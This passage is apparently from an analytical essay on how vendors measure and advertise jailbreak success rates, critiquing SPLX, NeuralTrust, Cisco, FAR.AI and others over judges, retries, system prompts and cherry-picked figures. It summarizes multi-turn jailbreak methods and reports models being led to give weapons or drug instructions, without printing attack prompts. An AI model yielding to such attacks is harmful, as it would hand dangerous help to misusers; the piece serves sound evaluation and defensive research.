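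| Attack | Up to 50 messages, own judge | Up to 10 messages, own judge | Up to 10 messages, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo went from fourth place to first, and Foot-in-the-Door from third to last. Requiring three judges to agree also excludes some real successes, so the rates in the last column are probably too low. Even so, most of Foot-in-the-Door's apparent success depended on its own lenient judge, and ActorBreaker's rate fell by more than half when it could no longer start again.

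Crescendo was no less effective with the smaller budget, perhaps because it rarely needed more than ten messages. If only the number of tries mattered, every attack should have become weaker. In another experiment, however, Zhang and colleagues found that repeating one fixed strategy, with some randomness in the wording, eventually worked about as well as trying a list of different strategies. An attacker who can restart therefore seems to need much less ingenuity.

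### An equal test

To measure the effect of the conversation itself, a tester would use the same goals, target configuration, judge and attacker (whether a model or a person) for single-turn and multi-turn attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* reports success rates above 70% for people holding conversations, against defences whose reported success rates were in single digits when software sent single messages. Some of that difference may come from using people instead of software.

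The number of replies from the target must be equal too, counting any that the software rolls back. With a budget of ten replies per goal, a tester could run three versions:

- The attacker sends the same single message ten times, each time in a new chat.
- The attacker sends ten different messages, each in a new chat, and uses the earlier replies to improve the next message.
- The attacker holds one conversation of ten turns.

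In each version, the tester counts the goals reached at least once. The second version's gain over the first comes from rewording and learning, and any further gain in the third comes from the context that builds up in the conversation. If the three versions reached 20, 35 and 40 goals out of 100, the context would account for only 5 of the 20 goals the third version gained over the first. Cisco's design can't separate these effects, because it compares one prompt from a database with a conversation that another model adapts turn by turn.

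Attacks that use the same number of replies can differ in how practical they are. An operator may well notice a user who sends ten openly harmful requests and block the account after the third. A gradual conversation might attract no attention until the last message, so it could be more dangerous to that operator even if both methods reached the same number of goals in the test.

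## How the target's configuration changes the rate

A vendor can attack a model directly through its API, with or without a system prompt that gives the model a job and some rules. It can also attack a finished product, such as a bank's assistant, where filters check messages, the model can look up accounts and the operator can ban abusive users. A vendor that reports only the model's name leaves out which of these it attacked.

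System prompts and filters usually lower the attack success rate. But a product can also have weaknesses that no test of the bare model would find, because it has things the bare model lacks, such as customer records to leak or an email account to misuse. Even a test of the bare model may involve filters, because the model's developer can run them on API traffic.

### Settings to state

Another tester who wanted to repeat a vendor's test would need at least these settings:

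| Setting | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and test date | Developers update models without renaming them. One name can also cover several models, as when Qualys tested a small distilled model under the headline "DeepSeek". |
| System prompt, in full | It can forbid whole subjects, but it can also contain secrets for an attacker to extract. |
| Reasoning mode | A model may resist better or worse when it reasons before it answers. |
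| Temperature | More randomness can give repeated attempts a better chance. |
| Maximum output length | A short limit can cut a reply off before the harmful part. A long one gives the judge more text to misread. |
| Tools and data | A model that can send email can do things that a model without tools can only describe. |
| Filters | The developer, the operator and an outside vendor may each run one. |
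| Account controls | Rate limits and bans reduce the number of attempts. |

Testing software also has settings. According to Zscaler's manual for the platform that SPLX built, users specify the attack languages, the longest message the target accepts, and whether to allow attacks that span several messages.

Two other settings on that platform can change the result without changing the target's replies. The tester states whether the target is public or internal and whether it looks up documents, and by default the platform uses this information to weight each kind of failure in the risk score. The tester can also enter the stock message that a filter returns when it blocks something, and the platform then counts any matching reply as a pass. An exact match is fairly safe, but the platform also accepts patterns, and a loose one could pass a reply that opens with "I can't help with that" and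 then helps anyway.

### SPLX's tests of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and SPLX (SplxAI in its earlier reports) published its test results a day later. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, but the report is still useful because SPLX published scores for all three configurations it tested. In *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), SPLX reports that it ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against the model with no system prompt, with a "basic" one, and with one produced by its own prompt-hardening tool. It tested OpenAI's older GPT-4o the same way. The scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

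| Model and system prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, none | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| GPT-5, basic | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| GPT-5, hardened | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o, none | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| GPT-4o, hardened | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

Security covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data, and safety covers harmful content. Business alignment measures whether an assistant refuses off-topic tasks and avoids leaking information or promoting competitors. In a fourth category, hallucination and trustworthiness, GPT-5 scored 100 with either prompt, but SPLX gives no score for GPT-5 without a prompt.

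The basic prompt raised GPT-5's overall score by 46 points. SPLX's tool then lowered it by 2, from 57 to 55, even though it raised security by 12 points and business alignment by 24. A plain average of the four categories would have risen from 61 to 69. A weighted average with fixed weights could have fallen from 57 to 55 only if safety, the one category that got worse, had a weight of at least about 70%. SPLX's explanation of its scoring doesn't give the weights.

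Part of the bare model's low score was unavoidable, because a model with no system prompt has no assigned topic to stay on and no instructions about whose competitors to avoid recommending. Both of OpenAI's models scored close to zero on business alignment without a system prompt, and so did xAI's Grok 4 when SPLX tested it that July.

SPLX wrote that its tool brought GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", although safety was the category whose score fell. To its credit, SPLX published that result. It also argued that the remaining gaps made runtime guardrails like its own "indispensable", but none of the three configurations included those guardrails.

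### How a score of 11 became an 89% jailbreak rate

Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) reported that GPT-5 failed 89% of the time without a system prompt, 43% with a basic one and 45% with a hardened one. The 89% figure spread through the press but does not appear in SPLX's report. The three rates equal 100 minus the overall scores of 11, 57 and 55.

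Other outlets described the 89% as a share of attacks. Security Buzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* called the figure a "jailbreak success rate" and gave the score of 11 in the same sentence. Doyle (2025), in *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak That Bypasses Safety Controls*, wrote that the model would "fall for a whopping 89% of attacks". According to iHLS's *Security Testing Reveals Major Vulnerabilities in GPT-5’s Default Configuration*, GPT-5 was vulnerable to 89% of more than 1,000 prompts.

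Subtracting an SPLX score from 100 doesn't give an attack success rate, because SPLX doesn't count all failures equally. According to SPLX's *Model Benchmarks*, failures in high-risk tests bring a larger penalty, and those tests also carry more weight in the category score. Suppose a vendor runs 500 attacks that try to leak data and 500 that try to lead the assistant off topic, and counts the leaks three times as heavily. A model that fails every leak test and passes all the others scores 25. Subtracting that from 100 suggests that 75% of the attacks succeeded, when only half did.

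The true share for GPT-5 could be above or below 89%. Either way, it wouldn't be a jailbreak rate, because the overall score also covers off-topic answers and praise for competitors.

Some later accounts were less accurate. United Nations University's *AI Social Engineering* states that the bare model failed 89% of security tests, but the model's security score was 2.26, so even subtracting the score from 100 would have given almost 98%. The article also says that GPT-5 with the basic prompt failed 43% of business alignment tests, but 43 was its score in that category. CyberInsider correctly described the 11 as a composite metric. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) used the category scores instead, but got the security score slightly wrong.

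SPLX itself caused a different confusion, about where the basic prompt came from. It describes the prompt as "minimal, generic" in its method section but attributes it to OpenAI in its summary. CyberInsider and Doyle followed the summary, and United Nations University equated the prompt with ChatGPT's standard safety. SPLX used its own basic prompt in the Grok 4 report a month earlier, so it probably did here too. If so, SPLX didn't test ChatGPT, and ChatGPT users can learn very little from the 43%.

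OpenAI and Microsoft had described GPT-5 differently from SPLX. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft's red team found that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about SPLX's results, a spokesperson pointed to tests with StrongREJECT, in which GPT-5 did about as well as GPT-4o, as SC Media reported. SPLX's technology chief, Ante Gojsalic, replied that the two companies had "probably" chosen tests that weren't relevant to industry.

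The overall scores don't contradict OpenAI's results, because StrongREJECT doesn't test for off-topic answers. The safety scores are harder to reconcile, since SPLX gave GPT-4o 98 and GPT-5 only 52 with hardened prompts. One possible reason is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give a safe, partly helpful answer where an older model would refuse. A judge that mainly looked for refusals could have counted such answers as successful attacks. This is a guess, because SPLX's report doesn't describe its judge.

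### Whether the tests stayed the same

When SPLX added the basic prompt to GPT-4o, the safety score rose from 20 to 95, but the security score fell from 82 to 52. SPLX doesn't comment on the fall. If both runs used the same attacks, the prompt's safety instructions made the model much easier to trick.

A system prompt gives attackers something new to steal. Without one, an attempt to make the model reveal its instructions can't succeed, so a tester would have to skip that test or count it as a pass. Such passes can't have contributed much, though, because GPT-5 scored only 2.26 on security on the same test suite without a system prompt.

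The attacks may also have differed between configurations. According to SplxAI's July 2025 manual, the company's software uses AI to generate attacks and tailors them to the target's domain and settings. A bare model has no domain, so the attacks on it may well have differed from those on an assistant with a specific job. SPLX states that the two models faced the same test suite but does not say whether the three configurations did.

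The score of 82 may also be wrong. In July, SplxAI had given GPT-4o without a system prompt 33.78 for security, 18.04 for safety and 0 for business alignment. In August, the safety and business alignment scores were almost the same, but the security score was 48 points higher. With the July figure, the basic prompt would have raised security from 34 to 52, which is the expected direction. A changed test, a new version of GPT-4o or a mistake could each explain the jump, and the company's reports don't give enough information to tell which.

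To measure the effect of a system prompt, a vendor has to send the same attacks with and without it. Attacks that make sense only with a system prompt, such as attempts to reveal it, need a separate success rate.

### Grok 4 and tuning on the test

SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025) makes a before-and-after claim for the company's prompt-hardening tool. In the headline, the company says it "Tested and Fixed" xAI's model. The team wrote a system prompt for a finance chatbot, ran the tool on it and attacked the model with more than 1,000 scenarios.

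| Grok 4's system prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Basic | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Hardened | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

The summary credits the tool with raising "alignment to 98%". Most of the gain came from the basic prompt, which SplxAI compares to what an average software company would write. The tool added about 3 points for security, 1 for safety and 12 for business alignment. A customer should look at those numbers, because no finance company would launch a chatbot without instructions.

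The ranking of models also depends on the prompt. Without one, GPT-4o scored well above Grok 4 in July. With a basic prompt, Grok 4's security score was 91, compared with 52 for GPT-4o and 43 for GPT-5 in the August report. The prompts and attacks probably differed between the two reports, so these scores don't show that Grok 4 is the most secure of the three. But the scores without a prompt would have been a poor guide for a company choosing between them.

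SplxAI also claims that more than 99% of its prompt injections worked on Grok 4 without a system prompt, making it follow hostile instructions and leak restricted data. SplxAI doesn't explain what restricted data a model without a system prompt had to leak, or whose instructions the hostile ones overrode. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* reported that "success rates jumped to 90%" with light prompting. That figure was the security score, but a reader used to attack success rates could easily conclude that the prompt had made Grok less safe.

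The tool's method is a bigger problem for the claim. According to SplxAI, the tool takes the attacks that succeeded, rewrites the system prompt and retests until the model resists the original attacks. SPLX's *Prompt Hardening*, the tool's manual page, describes a similar process in which the customer picks the weaknesses to fix and the tool works from earlier test results.

Suppose 60 of 100 attacks succeed, and the tool adds rules until none of them does. If the same rules stop only two-thirds of the new attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the success rate on new attacks is 20%, but a test that reuses the old attacks would measure zero. SplxAI doesn't say whether its final attacks on Grok 4 were new. Its software generates attacks for each test, so the wording may have differed, but the attacks probably still drew on the same database and techniques. Real attackers can look for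 techniques that the tool doesn't use. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences with reported rates near zero by designing attacks for that particular defence.

The usual remedy is to set some test material aside before the tuning starts. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code* describes how a Stanford team did this when it tuned system prompts to make models write more secure code. The team collected 500 requests that had led to insecure code and reserved 250 for evaluation. It expanded the other 250 into 80,000 variants and tuned the prompts on those.

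### An earlier before-and-after test

SplxAI's *System Prompt Hardening* (2024) is more informative than the later reports because it gives attack counts and prints the prompts in full. SplxAI tested the tool on two mock travel assistants, one with a very poor system prompt and one with a better one.

| Original prompt | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor | 1,319 of 1,987 (66%) | 353 of 1,610 (22%) |
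| Better | 1,173 of 1,734 (68%) | 281 of 1,889 (15%) |

SplxAI gives both starting rates as 67%. The number of attacks changed between the runs, so the before and after tests can't have been identical, though that alone doesn't explain the improvement. If the second run on the first assistant had left out 377 of the original successful attacks, the rate would have fallen only to about 59%, rather than 22%. But SplxAI had again used the first run's results to write the new prompts.

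Some of the improvement probably came from language rules in the new prompts. Both tell the assistant not to answer messages that mix languages, and one also tells it to reject any message that isn't in English. The English-only rule blocks attacks in other languages, but it also blocks travellers who write in them. SplxAI says it checked that the assistants still answered permitted questions, but it doesn't publish how often they did.

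Both new prompts still contain the secret key to the company's price-lookup service. An engineer could have moved the key out of the prompt, and then no wording would have made the model reveal it.

### The reasoning setting on Grok 4.1 Fast

Besides the system prompt, the operator's choice of reasoning mode can also affect the rate. In Cisco's 2026 study of closed models, Conley and Chang tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and on. Turning it on lowered the multi-turn attack success rate by almost 45 points, from 88.30% to 43.47%, but lowered the single-turn rate by only 10 points.

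The reasoning setting therefore mattered more than switching models might have. With reasoning on, Grok was about 36 points behind Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the best model in the multi-turn test. Help Net Security describes the non-reasoning mode as the default, so an operator who didn't change the setting would have had the weaker version.

This comparison is better controlled than SPLX's, because Cisco used the same model, testing software and prompt bank for both modes. Chance can't explain a gap of this size with about 466 multi-turn attacks per mode. Judge errors could explain part of it if Grok's replies read differently in the two modes.

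The result also covers only one model and doesn't mean that reasoning protects models in general. DeepSeek-R1 was also a reasoning model, and Cisco had jailbroken it on every request.

Cisco says that, to its knowledge, no public benchmark or model card captures an effect as large as this one. Conley and Chang want developers to document how settings such as reasoning modes, temperature and filter strictness affect safety. Vendors could follow the same advice in their own reports. SPLX explains that GPT-5 switches between quick answers and longer reasoning, but it doesn't state which it attacked.

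### Who should use a bare-model test

Developers who build on an API have good reason to want results for the bare model, because they start from it and need to know how much they will have to rely on the system prompt and filters. If two models cost the same and one complies with nearly every harmful request unless its system prompt tells it not to, the other is probably the safer choice for a team that may write a careless prompt.

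Bare-model tests also matter for misuse. Someone who wants instructions for a crime can avoid the filters on a bank's assistant by opening their own API account and leaving the system prompt empty, so the relevant rate is the one for the least protected access they can get. SPLX's overall score is a poor measure of this risk because it also covers whether the model recommends a competitor, which is irrelevant to misuse.

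The same result would mislead a company buying a finished assistant. SplxAI's Grok 4 report lists "hobbyist scripts" and misconfigured developer keys as typical uses of a model with no system prompt, and these are very different from a bank's assistant. SplxAI wrote in 2024 that tests of the bare model often reveal "far more gaps than are relevant" to the assistants built on it. That is a good argument for testing the assistant, and it applies equally to the headline figures SPLX published about GPT-5.

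A bare model's score can be a very poor forecast of the product's. SplxAI's scores for Grok 4 rose from almost nothing to around 90 with a short prompt. A product can also be less safe than its model. If a bank's assistant can open any customer's account, an attacker may need only a polite request and another customer's account number, and no test of the bare model would include that. Vendors reply that a product can't be much better than the model inside it, and Cisco's Amy Chang told Help Net Security that the base model "sets the floor" for any production system. This is partly right, because a filter will miss some attacks and the model then has to refuse them by itself.

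## How the choice of harmful requests and headline figures changes the rate

Even with a sound judge and a fully described target, a vendor must choose which harmful requests to send and which results to put in the headline. Either choice can change the published rate by tens of percentage points while the model stays the same.

### Requests that are not harmful

The best-documented example comes from academic researchers who don't sell filters. In *JailbreakRadar* (2024), Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods. They drew up 16 categories of forbidden use from AI companies' usage policies and collected ten requests for each. Two people checked that every request violated the policy for its category. Chouldechova and colleagues used these 160 requests in their retry experiment.

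Without any jailbreak, an average of 41% of these requests succeeded across eight models. This baseline ranged from 31% on Llama 2 to 52% on Vicuna, an open model with no specific safety training. The table shows the six categories with the highest baselines and four of the more obviously harmful categories.

| Category | Plain requests | Average with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| AI usage disclosure | 94% | 64% |
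| Impersonation | 88% | 61% |
| Political activities | 86% | 67% |
| Adult content | 83% | 61% |
| Well-being infringement | 79% | 64% |
| Unauthorized practice | 78% | 64% |
| Malicious software | 15% | 44% |
| Physical harm | 10% | 40% |
| Terrorist content | 8% | 34% |
| Hate, unfairness or harassment | 6% | 38% |

The first six categories account for more than three-quarters of the successes by requests sent without a jailbreak. In the other ten, such requests succeeded only about 15% of the time on average. Jailbreaks made the models comply less often in the first six. A model that will answer a question anyway doesn't need to be tricked, and encoding or disguising the question may only make it unreadable or suspicious.

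Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to find out why so many succeeded. The ten in the adult category include one for tips on using adult dating apps, one about how adult websites charge for subscriptions, and one about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Answering these three wouldn't violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading.

In a comparison with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force during the study, one of the ten political requests clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. The policy banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific groups. The request that clearly broke it was for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it.

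Most of the other requests were worded as questions about whether the model "can" do something, so a model could say yes without doing it. Given a request for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, Llama 3 wrote a generic greeting with blanks for the candidate's name and district. The two harmless requests were for policy proposals and for a large number of campaign posts, and Llama 3 replied by asking for more details.

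Chu and colleagues concluded that political attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call this misleading, and they seem to be right. The borderline requests leave some room for argument, because OpenAI's policy also banned "facilitating" campaigns, which a strict reader could take to include giving general advice. But few buyers would consider advice on campaigning a security failure.

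Including harmless requests in the test also penalizes the more helpful model. If one model answers questions about dating apps and another refuses them, the second gets the lower attack success rate. A vendor's filter that blocks such questions will seem to stop attacks when it is raising false alarms.

### The baseline check

Promptfoo recommends sending every request without any attack before trying a jailbreak. It warns that if many requests already succeed, the test is measuring bad labels or a poorly matched rubric instead of how easy the model is to jailbreak.

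Suppose a vendor tests a jailbreak on 100 requests, 40 of which are harmless and always answered. The model refuses the other 60 without the jailbreak, but answers 12 of them with it. The vendor would report a success rate of 52%, although the jailbreak worked on only 20% of the harmful requests. The vendor could detect the problem by running the same requests without the jailbreak, because the model would still answer 40% of them. Subtracting this baseline from 52% leaves 12 points, which is too low because the harmless requests are still in the denominator. To get the correct rate, the vendor would have to remove them and divide 12 by 60.

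A high baseline can also mean that the model is unsafe, so someone has to read the successful replies. A low baseline is more reassuring but doesn't prove the requests are harmful, since an overcautious model may refuse harmless ones too. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro had a baseline of zero, so they could attribute every success to the attacks.

### How the category mix moves the total

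Even if every request is harmful, the overall success rate depends on the share of requests from each category. If category c makes up a share w_c of the requests and has a success rate of a_c, the overall rate is the sum of w_c × a_c over all categories. The next table gives invented rates for two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 80% | 40% |
| Fraud | 30% | 30% |
| Weapons | 5% | 25% |
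| Total with a 70/20/10 mix | 62.5% | 36.5% |
| Total with a 10/20/70 mix | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| Equal average of the categories | 38.3% | 31.7% |

For model A, the first mix gives 56 + 6 + 0.5 = 62.5%, and the second gives 8 + 6 + 3.5 = 17.5%. Model A looks worse than the other model with the first mix and better with the second, although neither model has changed. A vendor could choose either mix for ordinary reasons, such as having more profanity requests on file.

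An equal average gives each category the same weight, however many requests it contains. This removes the effect of the mix of requests but makes the result depend on how the vendor defines the categories. If the vendor splits profanity into four categories, such as one for each of four languages, and model A fails on 80% of the requests in each, the equal average rises from 38.3% to 59.2%.

A vendor can also weight failures by severity. Suppose it sends equal numbers of profanity, fraud and weapons requests. If failures count as 1, 10 and 100 points respectively, model A scores 8.8 and model B scores 28.4. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the scores are almost equal, at 1.55 and 1.75. The weights reflect how bad the vendor thinks each failure is, so no experiment can determine the right ones. SPLX uses severity weights but doesn't publish them.

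Comparing one category with another is also risky. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that nobody calibrates how hard the requests are, so a model may get easy requests about adult content and hard ones about hate speech. If both sets of requests reflected what people ask a deployed system, the comparison would show which kind of failure is more common in use.

Small categories add random error. With ten requests in a category, a single one moves the rate by ten points. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a test of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, used 7,826 requests in ten categories. If they were evenly spread, each category had about 780, enough to keep the random error on a plain request rate below four points either way. (The size of the list doesn't show whether the requests were harmful, though.)

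### Failures that should not share a percentage

The anonymous web page *LLM Risk Assessment · DeepSeek Model Evaluation* reports a test of a DeepSeek model with 835 prompts in 22 categories, ranging from profanity and copyright to weapons of mass destruction and child exploitation. The model failed 39.9% of the tests, but this overall rate combines very different results. No attacks succeeded in the hate speech, radicalization or political content categories, while 80% succeeded in each of the categories for malicious code, explosive devices and illegal drugs.

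If the categories were equally large, leaving out the three with no successes would raise the total to 46%, and leaving out the three at 80% would lower it to 34%. An anonymous page is weak evidence about DeepSeek, but any vendor's total would depend just as much on which categories were included. The result for political content also differs from that of Chu and colleagues, whose political requests usually succeeded without any attack, so the two tests probably used very different requests under a similar heading.

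Profanity, off-topic talk, factual errors and help with weapons need separate rates because their consequences and remedies differ. Profanity may embarrass a bank but be fine in a game. An assistant that goes off topic has failed the operator, who can usually tighten the system prompt. Factual errors can occur without an attacker, and better source documents may fix them. Help with weapons could harm people who never used the product, so even a very low rate may be unacceptable, whereas a bank might reasonably launch an assistant that goes off topic in 5% of tests.

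Vendors combine different kinds of failure. AppSOC put hallucinations and jailbreaks into one risk score, and SPLX lists checks for mentions of competitors among the "critical subcategories" of its security testing. *DeepSeek-V3 Risk Report* (2025), from the AI-security company Lakera, gave DeepSeek V3 an overall risk score of 89.46, with category scores from 75 to 100. A buyer worried about one kind of attack should use the score for that category rather than the overall score.

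### The best of twenty results

Once a vendor reports results separately, it has many numbers to choose from. Suppose it tries five attack techniques on four categories, with ten trials for each of the 20 combinations, and the true success rate is 30% everywhere. One combination has about a 4.7% chance of six or more successes in ten trials. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.047)²⁰ ≈ 62%.

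With only ten trials per combination, the vendor could, by luck, truthfully advertise a rate of 60% or more in about 62% of such reports, when the true rate is 30%. The best combination would show 58% on average.

Real techniques also differ in strength, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the best option's rate generally rises with the number of options, even when testers choose it on one set of requests and measure it on another. Measuring on a second set removes the part of the lead that came from luck, so the winning combination in the example would fall back to about 30%.

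A claim of "up to 60%" is true if one of 20 combinations reached 60%, even if the other 19 reached only 20%. Readers need to know how many combinations were tested, how many trials each had, and what the typical result was. The same applies to a claim that a filter is "up to 99%" effective.

### NeuralTrust's three rates for Grok 4

NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company that sells red teaming and an AI gateway, reported in July 2025 that it had combined two multi-turn attacks to jailbreak xAI's Grok 4 two days after launch. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) gives success rates of 67% for instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin.

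Each of NeuralTrust's rates is for a single goal, so it measures how often the attack worked on that goal, not how many goals the attack reached. NeuralTrust could also have reported that the attack reached all three goals, a success rate of 100%. It deserves some credit for publishing the lower figures.

Pignati doesn't give the number of tries. The 67% could come from two successes in three tries, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The 30% needs at least ten tries if NeuralTrust rounded to whole percentages. If every goal got the same number of tries, each needed at least 30 to produce all three rates. Without the counts, readers can't tell whether Grok really resisted the toxin request better than the Molotov request.

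The number of goals is also unclear. Pignati writes that the team tested three. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*, the researchers started with the Molotov cocktail, then manually selected more goals from an earlier paper, and the method worked in "several of these cases", including the three with published rates. If other goals failed, they are missing from the results. The first prompts were too direct and set off Grok's safeguards, so the team made them subtler. NeuralTrust doesn't say whether it counted those failures in the 67%.

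Other companies then made the result sound more general. Adversa AI, another AI security company, summarized it as success rates "above 60% on prohibited content". Only the Molotov cocktail request had a rate above 60%, and the plain average of the three requests is 49%.

NeuralTrust has since added to the page, most recently in October 2026. A table now compares Grok 4's 30–67% with 10% for GPT-4o, but the GPT-4o figure is for a "hardened" configuration, while Grok 4 had no system prompt. The page also claims that multi-turn attacks succeed in 92.78% of "enterprise test environments as of 2026". Like Zscaler's 100%, this is a share of environments, not attacks. NeuralTrust would need at least 97 environments to get 92.78%, but it doesn't say how many it tested.

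The 92.78% also matches the multi-turn rate that Chang and colleagues at Cisco measured for one model, Mistral Large-2, in 2025. NeuralTrust attributes the figure to its own red-team data, and the match could be a coincidence, but a customer should ask for the counts. Another new figure, 73%, appears with two different sources. In the summary, it is the share of production deployments with an exploitable vulnerability, according to NeuralTrust's data, but further down it is the share of organizations with one, according to a survey by the research firm Gartner. These claims appear among pitches for the company's gateway and testing service, and readers can't check either from what NeuralTrust has published.

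### Ratios

A ratio such as Enkrypt AI's "11x" omits the two failure rates it compares. The ratio is the same whether two models fail 11% and 1% of tests or 0.011% and 0.001%, but only the first difference would matter to most buyers.

A ratio also depends heavily on the smaller of its two rates. Enkrypt's 11x figure compares 45% for DeepSeek-R1 with about 4% for OpenAI's o1. If the 4% came from 100 tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and the ratio could be from 4.5 to 41, even if the 45% were exact. By the same results, R1 passed 55% of the tests and o1 passed about 96%, so Enkrypt could have written that o1 was 1.7 times as likely to give a safe reply. Enkrypt could also choose from 15 comparisons (five categories for each of three rival models), and 11x was the largest.

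The press makes similar comparisons over time. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5's "raw ASR" fell from 89% to below 1% within two weeks of patching, but the 89% came from SPLX's overall score, which is not an attack success rate. By contrast, OpenAI published both rates when it compared its attack model GPT-Red with people.

A newer ratio comes from FAR.AI, a Berkeley research nonprofit that isn't a typical vendor but advertises its tests in much the same way. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) announced in July that finding a "universal jailbreak" cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

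The release is much more informative than most. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each model, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 with expert guidance. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain, such as cybersecurity. The subtitle says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once", but an attack that worked on 70% of the cyber requests would not count as a failure, so both models could have given many harmful replies.

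The hundredfold gap also applies only to Grok. The $14,200 is about 51 times the cost for Gemini. That figure also seems to reflect how much FAR.AI searched, because the bound would have been lower if it had stopped earlier. If one attack in 1,500 would work on GPT-5.6 Sol and the attacks were independent, a search of 1,500 would still find nothing about 37% of the time. With 95% confidence, FAR.AI could claim only that fewer than about one in 500 attacks would work, which corresponds to a cost of roughly $4,700, or 82 times Grok's $58.

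That difference is still enormous, so the main conclusion holds. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's own page, is more careful and says that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak "within the scope of our testing". It also gives a cost of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone. FAR.AI could have divided $14,200 by $24 and advertised a gap of nearly 600 times, but it used the figure for all domains.

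### Broken in 30 minutes

Some announcements contain no rate. AIM Intelligence, a Seoul company that sells automated red teaming and guardrails, issued a press release on 11 February 2026 titled *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*. The company announced that it had got Anthropic's newest model to give detailed instructions for biological and chemical weapons, and added that it had recently jailbroken Google's Gemini 3 Pro in under five minutes.

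If the instructions were real, this was a serious finding. But AIM Intelligence doesn't say how many requests it tried, how many people or accounts took part, or who checked that the instructions would work. It calls the attack "near-universal", which is a claim about a rate, but says only that it worked across "multiple sensitive topics", without saying how many.

The 30-minute figure is weak evidence of how hard the model was to break. Software that sends 100 attacks a minute makes 3,000 in half an hour, so it would succeed at least once 95% of the time even if each attack had only a one-in-1,000 chance. A person sending one message a minute would need a chance of about 2.3% per message to have even odds of succeeding at least once in the same time. The figure may also exclude preparation. An attacker with a technique that worked on last month's model needs less time than one who starts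 from nothing. Zscaler's median of 16 minutes to the first critical failure has the same problem, although it at least summarizes 25 environments.

NeuralTrust's "48 hours" measures the time since Grok's launch, so it depends partly on when the team started. It makes a good headline because readers are still interested in the new model. A company that attacks ten new models and succeeds on only one will write a press release about that one, and nobody outside the company will hear about the nine failures.

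People can even disagree about whether a model has been jailbroken. In June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic didn't consider it a real jailbreak. Amazon then found that Fable would look for security flaws if the request was phrased as fixing code. The US government responded with export restrictions, and Fable was unavailable for three weeks.

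Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was minor, because less capable models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that view, and Techzine admits that it knew few specifics. But the comparison usefully extends the baseline check, because a jailbreak gives an attacker little new if a freely available model gives the same help when asked plainly.

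### Selection with and without intent

A striking headline alone is not evidence that a vendor searched its results for the worst one, although this must sometimes happen. Chu and colleagues had no product to sell and had two people review every request, but they still classed dating advice as harmful.

Selection can happen at every step without anyone planning it. A researcher might try several topics and write up the one that worked. A marketing team that has never seen the full results might take the largest number from the summary, and a journalist might shorten "67% for one of three goals" to fit a headline. Each person may believe the number is representative. The statistical effect is the same as if someone had chosen the number to mislead, so readers should discount it just as much.

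An accusation of deliberate selection needs more evidence, such as a test plan that named a different main result, unpublished runs with lower rates, or messages in which staff asked for a more alarming figure. A vendor that changes its measure from one report to the next, always to the one that gives the highest rate, would also arouse suspicion, though there could be innocent reasons for a change. Enkrypt's 11x was the largest of its 15 ratios, but it published the other 14 as well, which suggests it was not trying to hide them.

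## What advertising law and older security markets say about test claims

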